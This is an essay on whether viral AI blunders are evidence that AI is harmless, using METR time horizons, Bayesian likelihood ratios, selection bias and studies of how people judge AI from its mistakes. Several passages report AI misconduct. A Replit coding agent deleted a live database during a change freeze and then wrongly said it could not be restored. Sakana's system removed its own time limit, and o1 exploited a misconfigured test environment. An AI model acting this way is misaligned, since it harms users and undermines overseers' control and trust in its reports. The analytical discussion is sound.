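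In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same autumn, had horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Claude could complete much longer tasks half of the time but was no better at completing tasks reliably. The 80% figure is more useful to people who need dependable work, though the 50% figure may matter more to those who can tolerate failures.

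The gap supports the sceptic's case, but it is too large to fit a simple model of compounding errors. If Claude made mistakes at a steady, independent rate, an 80% chance of success on a 27-minute task would shrink to about 9% on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR's estimate for such tasks was 50%. The model must therefore fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, while it completes many long ones either without serious errors or by correcting them. This means people can't rely on long plans failing automatically, though repeating a task the model can't do may achieve nothing.

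These numbers are uncertain. METR's plausible range for Claude's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. In January 2026 it raised the estimate to 320 minutes after changing its set of tasks, and a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons. AISI calculated in May that the 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months, so the late-2025 figure of 27 minutes is already out of date. Most of METR's tasks also have a clear test of success, which many real plans lack.

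### When unreliability protects people

An error-prone system is least dangerous when it gets only one attempt. If a fraudster phones a particular bank manager using a cloned voice and the voice gives a wrong account number, the fraudster can't easily call back, because the manager will be on guard.

Lack of feedback also protects people, because a system that can't tell whether a step worked can't repair it and may build many later steps on a failure. Feedback in practical biology can be slow and uninformative. A person may wait days to learn that a culture has died, without learning why, and each attempt uses up time and materials.

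Errors may also get the attacker caught. If each failure of the plan that works 30% of the time could end the whole campaign, the attacker may not get all ten independent tries.

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught | Chance of success within ten tries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Defenders can therefore make an unreliable attacker much less dangerous by noticing his failures, without making any single attempt harder. This matters a great deal when interpreting AISI's results, because its practice networks had no defenders. Even if defenders notice half of the attacker's failures, though, his overall chance of success is still higher than the 30% he has on a single try.

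A model's unreliability offers little protection when an attacker can try many times and easily tell which attempts succeeded. Software is the clearest case, because running code shows whether it works. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in a browser can install that browser on his own computer and let a model try thousands of times without being noticed. If one attempt in a thousand works, he can keep that one and discard the rest. The model's false statements waste only time and computing power. The attacker may still fail if the real target differs from his copy, or if the code works but sets off an alarm.

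Mass fraud works similarly, because every recipient of a message is a new attempt, and most of those who see through it delete it. Hackenburg and his colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so a hallucinated statistic may not even hinder the fraud.

The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest against plans that must work the first time, while people are watching, with slow or ambiguous feedback. A world takeover by a single AI system would probably include many steps like that. Breaking into software often doesn't, and the attacker can do much of the unreliable work in private before taking a risk in public.

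### Harm caused by the errors themselves

Errors can hinder someone who is using an AI system to do harm, but when people depend on the system's work, its errors harm them directly. At a 5% error rate per step, the 32-step attack has a 19% chance of going perfectly, while a 32-step hospital procedure has an 81% chance of at least one mistake.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Specialised products did better, but when researchers at Stanford tested legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, two of them gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time and a third more than 34%. The judge and the opposing lawyers in New York could look up the cases and discover that they didn't exist, but a client who asks for advice and never goes to court has nobody to check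 it for him.

An invented fact in a chat does nothing until a person acts on it, but an agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions by itself, can act on its own mistake. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that errors can grow in this way, through the tools an agent calls or the payments it makes. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, and had then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore it. That hallucination about its own action could have made a recoverable loss permanent.

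An essay from 2025 takes this kind of harm to its extreme. Its author dismisses most stories in which a superior intelligence destroys humanity, and tells one in which the AI is worse than the experts it replaces. A fictional company called Vastum buys an architecture firm and fires 99% of the architects. A developer then designs a block of flats by talking to a chatbot that never objects to a bad idea. The block has no boiler room and its flats fill with mould, but he still makes a profit because the residents bear the consequences. Other industries do the same, and the remaining experts spend their time fixing the machines' mistakes. Eventually, somebody connects an AI early-warning system to the nuclear launch system, and it mistakes a cloud of escaped balloons for incoming missiles.

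The author calls the story very unlikely and says it isn't a forecast. It requires the public to trust AI much more than it does today, and political power to be concentrated enough to override people's objections. The author expects a backlash and new regulation to come first. The last step also depends on officials giving a machine control over nuclear launches, which a government could refuse to do even if it were enthusiastic about chatbots.

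The scenario requires far less of the technology than other accounts of catastrophe do, though. The AI only has to be capable enough that people trust it and unreliable enough to fail them, and it need not intend any harm. Better models might not remove the danger, since people might hand over responsibility faster than the systems improve. A chatbot that miscounts letters is therefore a warning sign if someone is about to put it in charge of something.

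## How much a viral failure should change one's estimate

A chatbot's mistake is evidence that AI is not dangerous only if a harmless model is more likely to make it than a dangerous one is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the mistake if the model is harmless, divided by its probability if the model is dangerous. If the ratio is 1, the mistake should not change one's estimate of the danger. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the estimate should change.

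### Two made-up cases

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, such as breaking into company networks by itself. Then he learns that the model has failed at something. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, says how far his estimate should move:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{capability})}{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no capability})}$$

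The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

The table compares two failures, and all its probabilities are invented. In one, the model miscounts the letters in a word. In the other, an expert team spends weeks trying and failing to get the model to do something that every such break-in requires.

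| | Miscounted letters | Experts' failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this failure if the model has the capability | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of this failure if it doesn't | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.89 | 0.125 |
| Estimate before | 30% | 30% |
| Estimate after | about 28% | about 5% |

In a group of 1,000 imaginary models, 300 have the dangerous capability. If 80% of those 300 and 90% of the other 700 miscount letters, 870 models fail, and 240 of them, or about 28%, are dangerous. In the experts' case, only 30 of the 300 dangerous models fail, along with 560 of the others, so about 5% of the models that fail are dangerous.

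A harmless model would probably fail either test, but a dangerous model would rarely fail the experts' test, so failing that one is more informative. The capability requires the skill the experts tested, and the team worked hard to elicit it, so a dangerous model would probably have shown it. If the team had given up after an afternoon, a dangerous model might have failed half the time, and the estimate would fall only to about 21%.

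A sceptic may think the 0.8 in the first column is too high. If he thinks a model able to break into networks would miscount letters only 20% of the time, the same screenshot should lower his estimate from 30% to about 9%. The disagreement is about how often highly capable models make silly mistakes, which is a factual question. GPT-5.5 both miscounted "cranberry" and completed AISI's simulated attack, though in different settings. That is only one model, but its results fit 0.8 better than 0.2.

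If a wrong count is evidence that a model is harmless, a correct count must be evidence that it is dangerous. With the table's figures, a correct count would raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 46%, because 20% of dangerous models count correctly, compared with only 10% of harmless ones. Yet few of the people who were reassured when models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" seem to have become more worried when models began to count them correctly.

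### Wrong answers get posted and right ones don't

The table assumes that someone picked a question, asked it once and reported the answer whatever it was. Viral failures don't reach the public that way. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word once in 10,000 attempts, and a million people each ask once. About 100 of them get a wrong answer and may post a screenshot, while the rest have nothing worth posting.

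Suppose a million people ask a model the same question. If the model is wrong half the time, there will be about 500,000 wrong answers, and if it is rarely wrong, there will still be some. Either way, a person scrolling through social media will see a few screenshots of wrong answers and none of correct ones. Such a screenshot is almost equally likely to exist whether the model hardly ever fails or fails constantly, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. To tell the two apart, one needs to know how many people asked.

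Bored Panda's *57 Times AI Was Confidently Wrong In The Funniest Way Possible* (2026) draws on r/stupidAI, a Reddit forum whose members share AI's worst failures and, according to the article, don't expect AI to take over the world anytime soon. Because the forum collects only failures, its posts would look much the same whatever AI's error rate.

Many screenshots of one flaw are also close to a single observation. Twenty independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.89, would lower the estimate from 30% to about 4%. But if all twenty show the same flaw in the same model, the other nineteen add almost nothing, and the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

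Publicity about a failure can cause it to recur. Some weeks after Google's AI Overviews recommended glue on pizza, Fortune (2024), citing The Verge, reported that a question about how much glue to use still got the same advice. This time the system cited a Business Insider article about the original blunder. Fortune's reporters tried similar searches and got no AI answer.

Some screenshots are fake. Google's blog post about the same episode, *AI Overviews*, claimed that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots" along with the real ones. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but screenshots are easy to edit. Business Today's *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn* covers a chat in which a user repeatedly asked Gemini why KFC has that name, then mentioned ChatGPT, and Gemini seemed to joke about finding him. The post drew over 14.7 million views and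 jokes about an AI uprising, but Business Today couldn't authenticate it. When its reporters asked Gemini, the chatbot called the exchange staged, which they rightly noted proves nothing either.

### Questions chosen because they fool models

People who make these videos usually look for questions that produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 99% of trick questions right, and a comedian tries 300 of them. The chance that he finds at least one failure is

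$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

If someone tries enough questions, a capable model will probably fail at least one and a much weaker model almost certainly will, so a posted clip of a failure hardly distinguishes the two. The number of questions the person tried would be far more informative. If finding a failure took only two or three, the model probably fails often on questions of that kind.

Researchers build tests in the same way, asking people to write questions until a particular model gets one wrong and keeping only the questions it failed. Bowman (2021) explains in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that a low score on such a test shows little about ability, because any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made up of its own mistakes. A careful human would also score zero on a test made up only of judgement questions on which they disagree with the majority, as people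 often do.

Such tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, and the failures are real. Bowman objects to papers that cite the scores without mentioning how the researchers chose the questions. He calls this kind of mistake "underclaiming" and worries that it makes researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, because a company that can see its system working won't listen to people who say it doesn't work.

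### Impressive demonstrations are selected too

In mathematics, people share AI's successes but rarely its failures. The mathematician Terence Tao has described this as one of the biggest biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. Someone who applies a model to an unsolved problem and makes no progress has little reason to report it, and few people would share the report.

The examples he had in mind include problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success that Tao considered unusually clear. It also describes a new database of AI attempts at Erdős's problems, where only 1–2% of attempts succeeded.

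People seem to post whatever surprises them, which usually means a wrong answer to an easy question or a right answer to a hard one. Anyone who learns about AI mainly from viral posts will therefore think its abilities are more uneven than they are.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" and set out to supply the denominator. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their difficulty and interest. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody had to judge whether a proof was correct.

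A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to 5, at a cost of over $220,000 in computing.

Selective reporting distorts successes differently from silly failures. A model without mathematical ability would almost never produce a correct proof of an open conjecture by luck, so one verified proof is strong evidence of ability even if a thousand failures went unreported. Those failures are still needed to estimate how often the model succeeds and how much each success costs. Similarly, one verified break-in shows that a model can hack a system under those conditions, but if a company publishes only its best example, readers can't tell how reliable the model is.

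This reasoning holds only if the model solved the problem itself. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements often leave unclear how much mathematicians guided the model and whether the solution was already in its training text. The same two questions apply when a company demonstrates a model's dangerous skill.

Their results also include a real failure that resembles the experts' case in the table. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures, two to five at each, and settled none of them. If its average chance of success per attempt had been 2%, it would have failed all 172 only about 3% of the time, so its real chance was probably lower. The researchers wanted Astra to succeed, gave it tools and a large budget, and reported every completed attempt.

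Even this failure is limited evidence. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the test may understate its mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom also expect more spending to produce more solutions. The result concerns research mathematics, so it would lower an estimate of danger only for harms that require such mathematics.

### Behaviour that stops being alarming

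People can also discount an observation by deciding afterwards that it never mattered. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 18 September 2024) discusses two examples. In the first, the Japanese start-up Sakana had built a system that wrote computer science papers. When the system ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. In the second, testers told OpenAI's o1, codenamed Strawberry, to hack into a protected file that they had accidentally made inaccessible. The model used a badly configured part of their system to start a new test environment that contained the file.

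Alexander recalls that in 2010 people would have called this sort of behaviour a sign of real danger. Yet both incidents had ordinary explanations. The programmer Jimmy Koppel pointed out that Sakana's coding tool showed the model an error message and asked for a fix, and removing the time limit is an obvious fix for running out of time. OpenAI had told o1 to hack and had forgotten to exclude its own test system.

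Alexander compares reactions to alarming AI behavior with the history of tests for intelligence. Scientists once thought that beating the world chess champion would take real intelligence, but after a computer did so in 1997, people decided that it was only fast search. He suspects that people will treat signs of danger the same way, and that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He calls each event boring when considered alone and doesn't say that people are wrong to shrug, but he says that the whole series makes the shrugging look like moving the goalposts.

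The likelihood ratio helps explain how both impressions can be right. A harmless coding tool would probably also have removed Sakana's time limit, so that incident's ratio is close to 1. But the ratios multiply when incidents are independent. Ten such incidents, each 1.2 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, would raise a 30% estimate that the model is dangerous to about 73%, even though anyone could reasonably dismiss each one on its own. Ten reports of the same quirk would count roughly once, as with screenshots.

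Alexander's prediction was too sweeping, because Claude Mythos Preview's hacking still caused alarm in 2026 even though earlier models could already hack to some extent. In *What I'm Reading*, the blogger Rad Geek disputes Alexander's suggestion, in the same essay, that "intelligence" may turn out to be a meaningless concept. He thinks the concept is complex and has fuzzy boundaries, but he agrees that moving goalposts are a serious problem for anyone who proposes a test.

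### Goalposts that move the other way

Sceptics reply that believers in AI also shift the standard, lowering it until current systems meet it. The dispute is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus recalls defining AGI in 2023 as intelligence that is flexible, general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He says Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to coin the term, approved the definition.

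Marcus's best example of a lowered standard is a report that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a definition of AGI based on 100 billion dollars in profit. He remarks that the iPhone met that standard long ago. He also objects to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and contrasts it with the company's more demanding phrase from February 2023, "generally smarter than humans". That example is weaker because OpenAI published the charter in 2018, so it can't be a retreat from the later wording. Marcus insists that his own standard has not changed.

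*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) makes a similar case against a Nature essay arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Marcus introduces the article with another ridiculous AI failure, which adds little for the reasons above, but the article itself has better evidence. In one comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but they gave confident verdicts in cases where people withheld judgment, citing uncertainty.

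Changing a test can be fair. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 draws on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to argue that a fair revision makes a new prediction that could fail. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and an observer then found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already seen. The essay counts the ARC puzzles as fair because each new version specifies which further abilities it tests before models have mastered them.

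Suppose a sceptic said that AI would be dangerous once it could take over a simulated company network, and now asks for a network with active defenders. That change is fair if he announces it before anyone has run that test. It is less fair if he waits for the result and then finds a reason why it doesn't count. Someone who worries about AI should likewise name in advance a test result that would reassure him. Deciding beforehand how likely a result would be under each view makes the result much harder to explain away.

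### A checklist for a screenshot

In 2021 Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. A reader who comes across a screenshot can ask five similar questions:

1. **Which model was it?** The name of the product isn't enough, and the model may be out of date. Bowman found recent papers that cited a 2017 experiment as evidence about current systems, although by 2019 newer models made about half as many errors on the same test.
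2. **Which setting was it in?** A fast default mode says little about what the model can do with reasoning and tools. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* objects that Marcus took one of his lists of mistakes from the free version of ChatGPT.
3. **How many tries did it take?** In AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android*, a reporter checked a viral claim that ChatGPT produced three screens of gibberish when a user asked it to translate a medical term into Serbian. He got a normal translation. He suggests repeating the request in several new chats, since answers vary and OpenAI may already have fixed the fault. His own single success doesn't show that the original post was false.
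4. **Do variants fail?** If the model also gets similar questions wrong, the weakness is probably real. If only one famous wording fails, the problem may be a quirk of that wording.
5. **Is the task a component of anything harmful?** If an attacker doesn't need the skill or can get it elsewhere, the failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that harm, even if it happens every time.

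## How people judge AI from its mistakes

A viral miscount is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but people may still treat it as strong evidence. Four groups of researchers have tested what people conclude about an AI after watching it succeed or fail. Most of the experiments are about how well people then expect it to do at other tasks, and the argument from trivial failure starts with that kind of expectation.

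### One scale for people and machines

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people judge AI much as they judge each other. In its model, an observer assumes that a solver, human or machine, has a single level of ability θ and that each task has a single level of difficulty δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer doesn't know the solver's ability and uses Bayes' theorem to revise an estimate of it after each success or failure.

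This is a milder form of the ordering premise. A solver who fails an easy task will probably fail harder ones, but not certainly. The model also needs a condition about failures, for a stronger solver θ′ and a harder task δ′:

$$\frac{1-p(\theta',\delta')}{1-p(\theta,\delta')} \geq \frac{1-p(\theta',\delta)}{1-p(\theta,\delta)}$$

A strong solver fails much less often than a weak one on easy tasks, but both fail often on hard tasks, so failing an easy task is stronger evidence that a solver is weak. The researchers' February 2025 revision reverses this inequality, but the prediction they test follows only from the direction given here.

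Suppose a weak solver gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, while a strong solver gets 99% and 50%. An observer thinks a solver is equally likely to be weak or strong, then sees it answer one question. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
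| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
| Failure on an easy question | 9% | 14% |
| Failure on a hard question | 36% | 24% |
| Success on an easy question | 52% | 31% |
| Success on a hard question | 83% | 43% |

This is sensible reasoning about people. The mistake comes in when the observer has to guess how hard a task is for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that he mixes the true difficulty for the AI, $\delta^A$, with the difficulty for people, $\delta^H$:

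$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the observer assumes that every task is as hard for the AI as it is for people. The researchers don't call this irrational, because someone who knows little about AI needs a starting assumption, and learning about each task separately would take much longer. The assumption misleads people only to the extent that what the AI finds hard differs from what people find hard.

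### Easy and hard mathematics questions

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of adult online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave each question once to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human participants showed.

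This flat pattern may be limited to one old model. Google's Bard, which the researchers also tested, did worse on harder questions. Its chance of a right answer fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional 1% of people who missed the question, or roughly 24 points between a question that 10% missed and one that 90% missed. The researchers say they aren't making a general claim about AI.

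In a December 2023 experiment, 911 people estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have answered various questions correctly, with higher pay for accurate estimates. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. The first group expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they were wrong about which questions it would miss. Their estimates explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while the second group's estimates explained 39% of the variation in people's results.

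The next part of the experiment comes closest to testing the ordering premise. In it, 830 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a very hard question correctly, then saw its real answer to a different question and estimated again. Some saw it fail an easy question, some saw it fail a hard one, and others saw it succeed. Another 231 people judged a person instead of ChatGPT.

Failing an easy question lowered people's expectations of ChatGPT by roughly 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one did. This figure multiplies the study's estimate of about 0.07 points of belief per point of difficulty by the 68-point gap between its easy and hard questions. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points. The same calculation gives about 11 points for participants who judged a person instead of ChatGPT.

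So people did reason about ChatGPT as the ordering premise describes, but only weakly. Difficulty mattered more after a success, since seeing ChatGPT solve a hard question raised expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one task to a similar one. An easy failure would then matter less because it doesn't resemble the hard question they are asked about. If that is right, a miscounted letter should affect people's beliefs about hacking even less, because spelling and hacking are much less alike than two mathematics questions.

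Nearly all the participants had heard of systems like ChatGPT, but fewer than a quarter had ever used one. People who have since spent years using chatbots may react differently.

### The parenting chatbot

Many viral mistakes are strange as well as easy to avoid. In the summer of 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether strangeness matters, using a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey looks for the stored question closest to the user's and displays its staff-checked answer, rather than writing a new one. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

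For example, a user asked which brand of car seat is best. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much odder. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this and had other parents rate them to confirm that the answers in each pair were about equally unhelpful.

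They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful chatbot conversations followed by two unhelpful ones. Half saw mistakes that a person might have made, and the other half saw odd mistakes. The odd mistakes lowered people's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the humanlike ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. The odd mistakes reduced the share choosing the chatbot by about 9 percentage points.

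Among participants who hadn't known the website before, 3.4% of those who saw the understandable mistakes asked the chatbot something in the next three weeks, compared with 0.9% of those who saw the odd ones. The difference is statistically significant but is based on a handful of people. The participants hadn't asked the original questions themselves, so they had no personal reason to be annoyed.

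Dewey gave an odd answer when the nearest stored question was about something else, whereas a person who gave one would seem not to have been listening. The experiment varied how odd the mistakes were, not how easy the questions were, so it doesn't show that people overreact to mistakes on easy questions. But it does suggest why advice to put glue on pizza damages people's opinion of a chatbot more than an ordinary wrong date does.

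### From one subject to another

The mathematics experiment couldn't show whether a mistake in one subject changes what people expect in another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) used 16,347 questions on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. Then they saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate.

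For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their expectations of a model more often after a wrong answer (a 46% chance on average) than after a right one (32%). It predicted little change in people's beliefs about a model's arithmetic after the model correctly answered a question about a television sitcom. But when a model got a basic question about colour wrong, it predicted that people were likely to revise their view of how the model would do on a complex chemistry question.

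That last example is close to the ordering premise and crosses subjects, but the researchers warn that it may not hold generally. The many pairs that changed nothing are at least as relevant to viral failures, because they suggest that people often treat abilities as separate.

Vafa and colleagues then asked which models behave as people expect. In their made-up example, two models both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics and get wrong answers, whereas he would use the first only for arithmetic and get right ones.

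They scored eight real models with

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the probability that a person gives to a correct answer. The weight α sets how much it matters to distrust a wrong answer. An α of 1 describes a user who relies on the model whenever he is more than 50% sure of it, while an α of 99 describes one who has to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible result.

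| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

For the most careful users, GPT-4 matched expectations worst of the eight models, and Alpaca matched them best. The researchers conclude that very capable models can give people false confidence. That is plausible, but the difference at the 99% level is only 0.013. The scores also come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ranking.

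The overconfidence is consistent with a smaller experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which 117 people decided whether to give primary school and high school problems to an AI. The best choice was to use it only for the high school problems. When the researchers presented the AI in a human-like way, 34% of participants used it for both, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box. People who assume a single scale of ability may dismiss an AI after a silly mistake, or trust it with everything after an impressive success.

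Kelly, Kumar and colleagues found similar assumptions in January 2023 (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Their 203 participants answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how many another person or an AI would get right. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3 more questions right out of 12 than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Overall, participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less across kinds of question than a person's.

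Someone who expects an AI to be good at everything will find a silly mistake more surprising than someone who expects uneven abilities. That surprise may help explain why such mistakes get shared, though Kelly and colleagues didn't study that.

### An experiment that found no clear difference

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. The researchers published their hypotheses before collecting data from 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

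Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each one they got right. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. People do best under this system by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids. The average was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But it made little difference whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple ones and 25 after complex ones. Before rounding, the gap was closer to one cent, well within what chance would produce.

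Two other results point towards the original hypothesis. In survey questions, participants' ratings of whether AI in general is useful to them fell slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

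### Why the findings differ

| | Mathematics experiment | Diagram experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Dreyfuss and Raux | Anthis and colleagues |
| What participants saw | One real answer from ChatGPT | Ten results, with errors the researchers had planted |
| Easy and hard tasks | Questions that 9% or 77% of people got wrong, on average | Diagrams with 3 to 7 parts |
| What they then judged | The chance of success on a very hard question | How much to pay for using the tool on easy and hard diagrams |
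| Extra effect of easy errors | About 5 percentage points | About 1 cent, not significant |

The two findings may not conflict. Because the prize is 50 cents, a bidder who cares only about his average winnings should offer half a cent for every percentage point of expected success. The 5-point difference in the mathematics experiment would then be worth about 2.5 cents. The diagram experiment found a difference of one cent, with a margin of error of about two cents, so its result is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the earlier one. Anthis and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

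Averaging the bids may also have hidden an effect. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who noticed the opposite pattern could do the reverse. Their average bids might be similar even though they had learned very different things. The ordering premise is about what failure on an easy task implies about hard tasks, and Dreyfuss and Raux asked only about hard tasks.

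Anthis and colleagues prefer the explanation that people can cope with an odd pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. After ten examples and a summary, participants could see which diagrams the tool got wrong, but people who saw one surprising answer from ChatGPT had to guess where else it would fail. The researchers propose testing this explanation with errors that are harder to predict. If they are right, a viral failure should be especially misleading, because a single screenshot doesn't show what else the model gets wrong.

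Another possible explanation is that people have become used to AI making silly mistakes since 2023. The result for people who see little about AI is consistent with this, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

### Beliefs about catastrophic risk

None of these experiments tested whether seeing an AI fail changes people's beliefs about catastrophic risk. Their findings may not apply to those beliefs, since people can expect a chatbot to fail at mathematics without thinking AI is safe. The two reactions to Husk's videos in The Poke, relief after "Seventeen" and a warning about trust after "December", show that similar mistakes can either reassure or worry people.

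An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning people to five groups:

1. One group watches a clip by the same comedian that has nothing to do with AI.
2. Another watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word.
3. A third watches the same chatbot count them correctly.
4. A fourth reads about the 32-step attack in AISI's tests.
5. The last watches the miscount and then reads about the attack.

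Comparing the miscount group with the first group would show whether the failure reassures people. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the failure makes people take a warning less seriously, which could matter more in practice. The group that sees the correct count would show whether people are consistent, meaning that they worry a little more after a success.

Participants would need to answer several questions, because a single question about "danger" would mix up different beliefs. The researchers could ask how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity this century, that the best current model could break into a weakly defended company network, and that mistakes by AI will cause a serious accident. They should also ask how useful participants think AI is and how much they trust AI companies' warnings. If the miscount lowered only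 the ratings of usefulness, that would be evidence that people don't equate uselessness with harmlessness.

Many people may start with an estimate of 1% or less on the question about catastrophe, so a funny video can hardly lower it. Answers to the question about hacking have more room to change, and they can be compared with AISI's results. The researchers could also ask people to rate how worried they are on a scale.

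The experiment would have to be large. If people's answers typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points, detecting a difference of 3 points between two groups four times out of five takes

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 30^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group, or about 7,800 in all. A 3-point effect is a reasonable guess, since easy failures made only about 5 points' difference in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, where the failure and the prediction both concerned mathematics.

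Watching a single clip is also a poor substitute for using social media, where someone may see failures every week for years, with captions that state a conclusion. In a second version, researchers could pay some volunteers to follow an account like Husk's for a month and others to follow a comedian who never mentions AI. They should question participants in both versions again some months later, because the effects of the AI persuaders in Hackenburg's study had mostly worn off by then.
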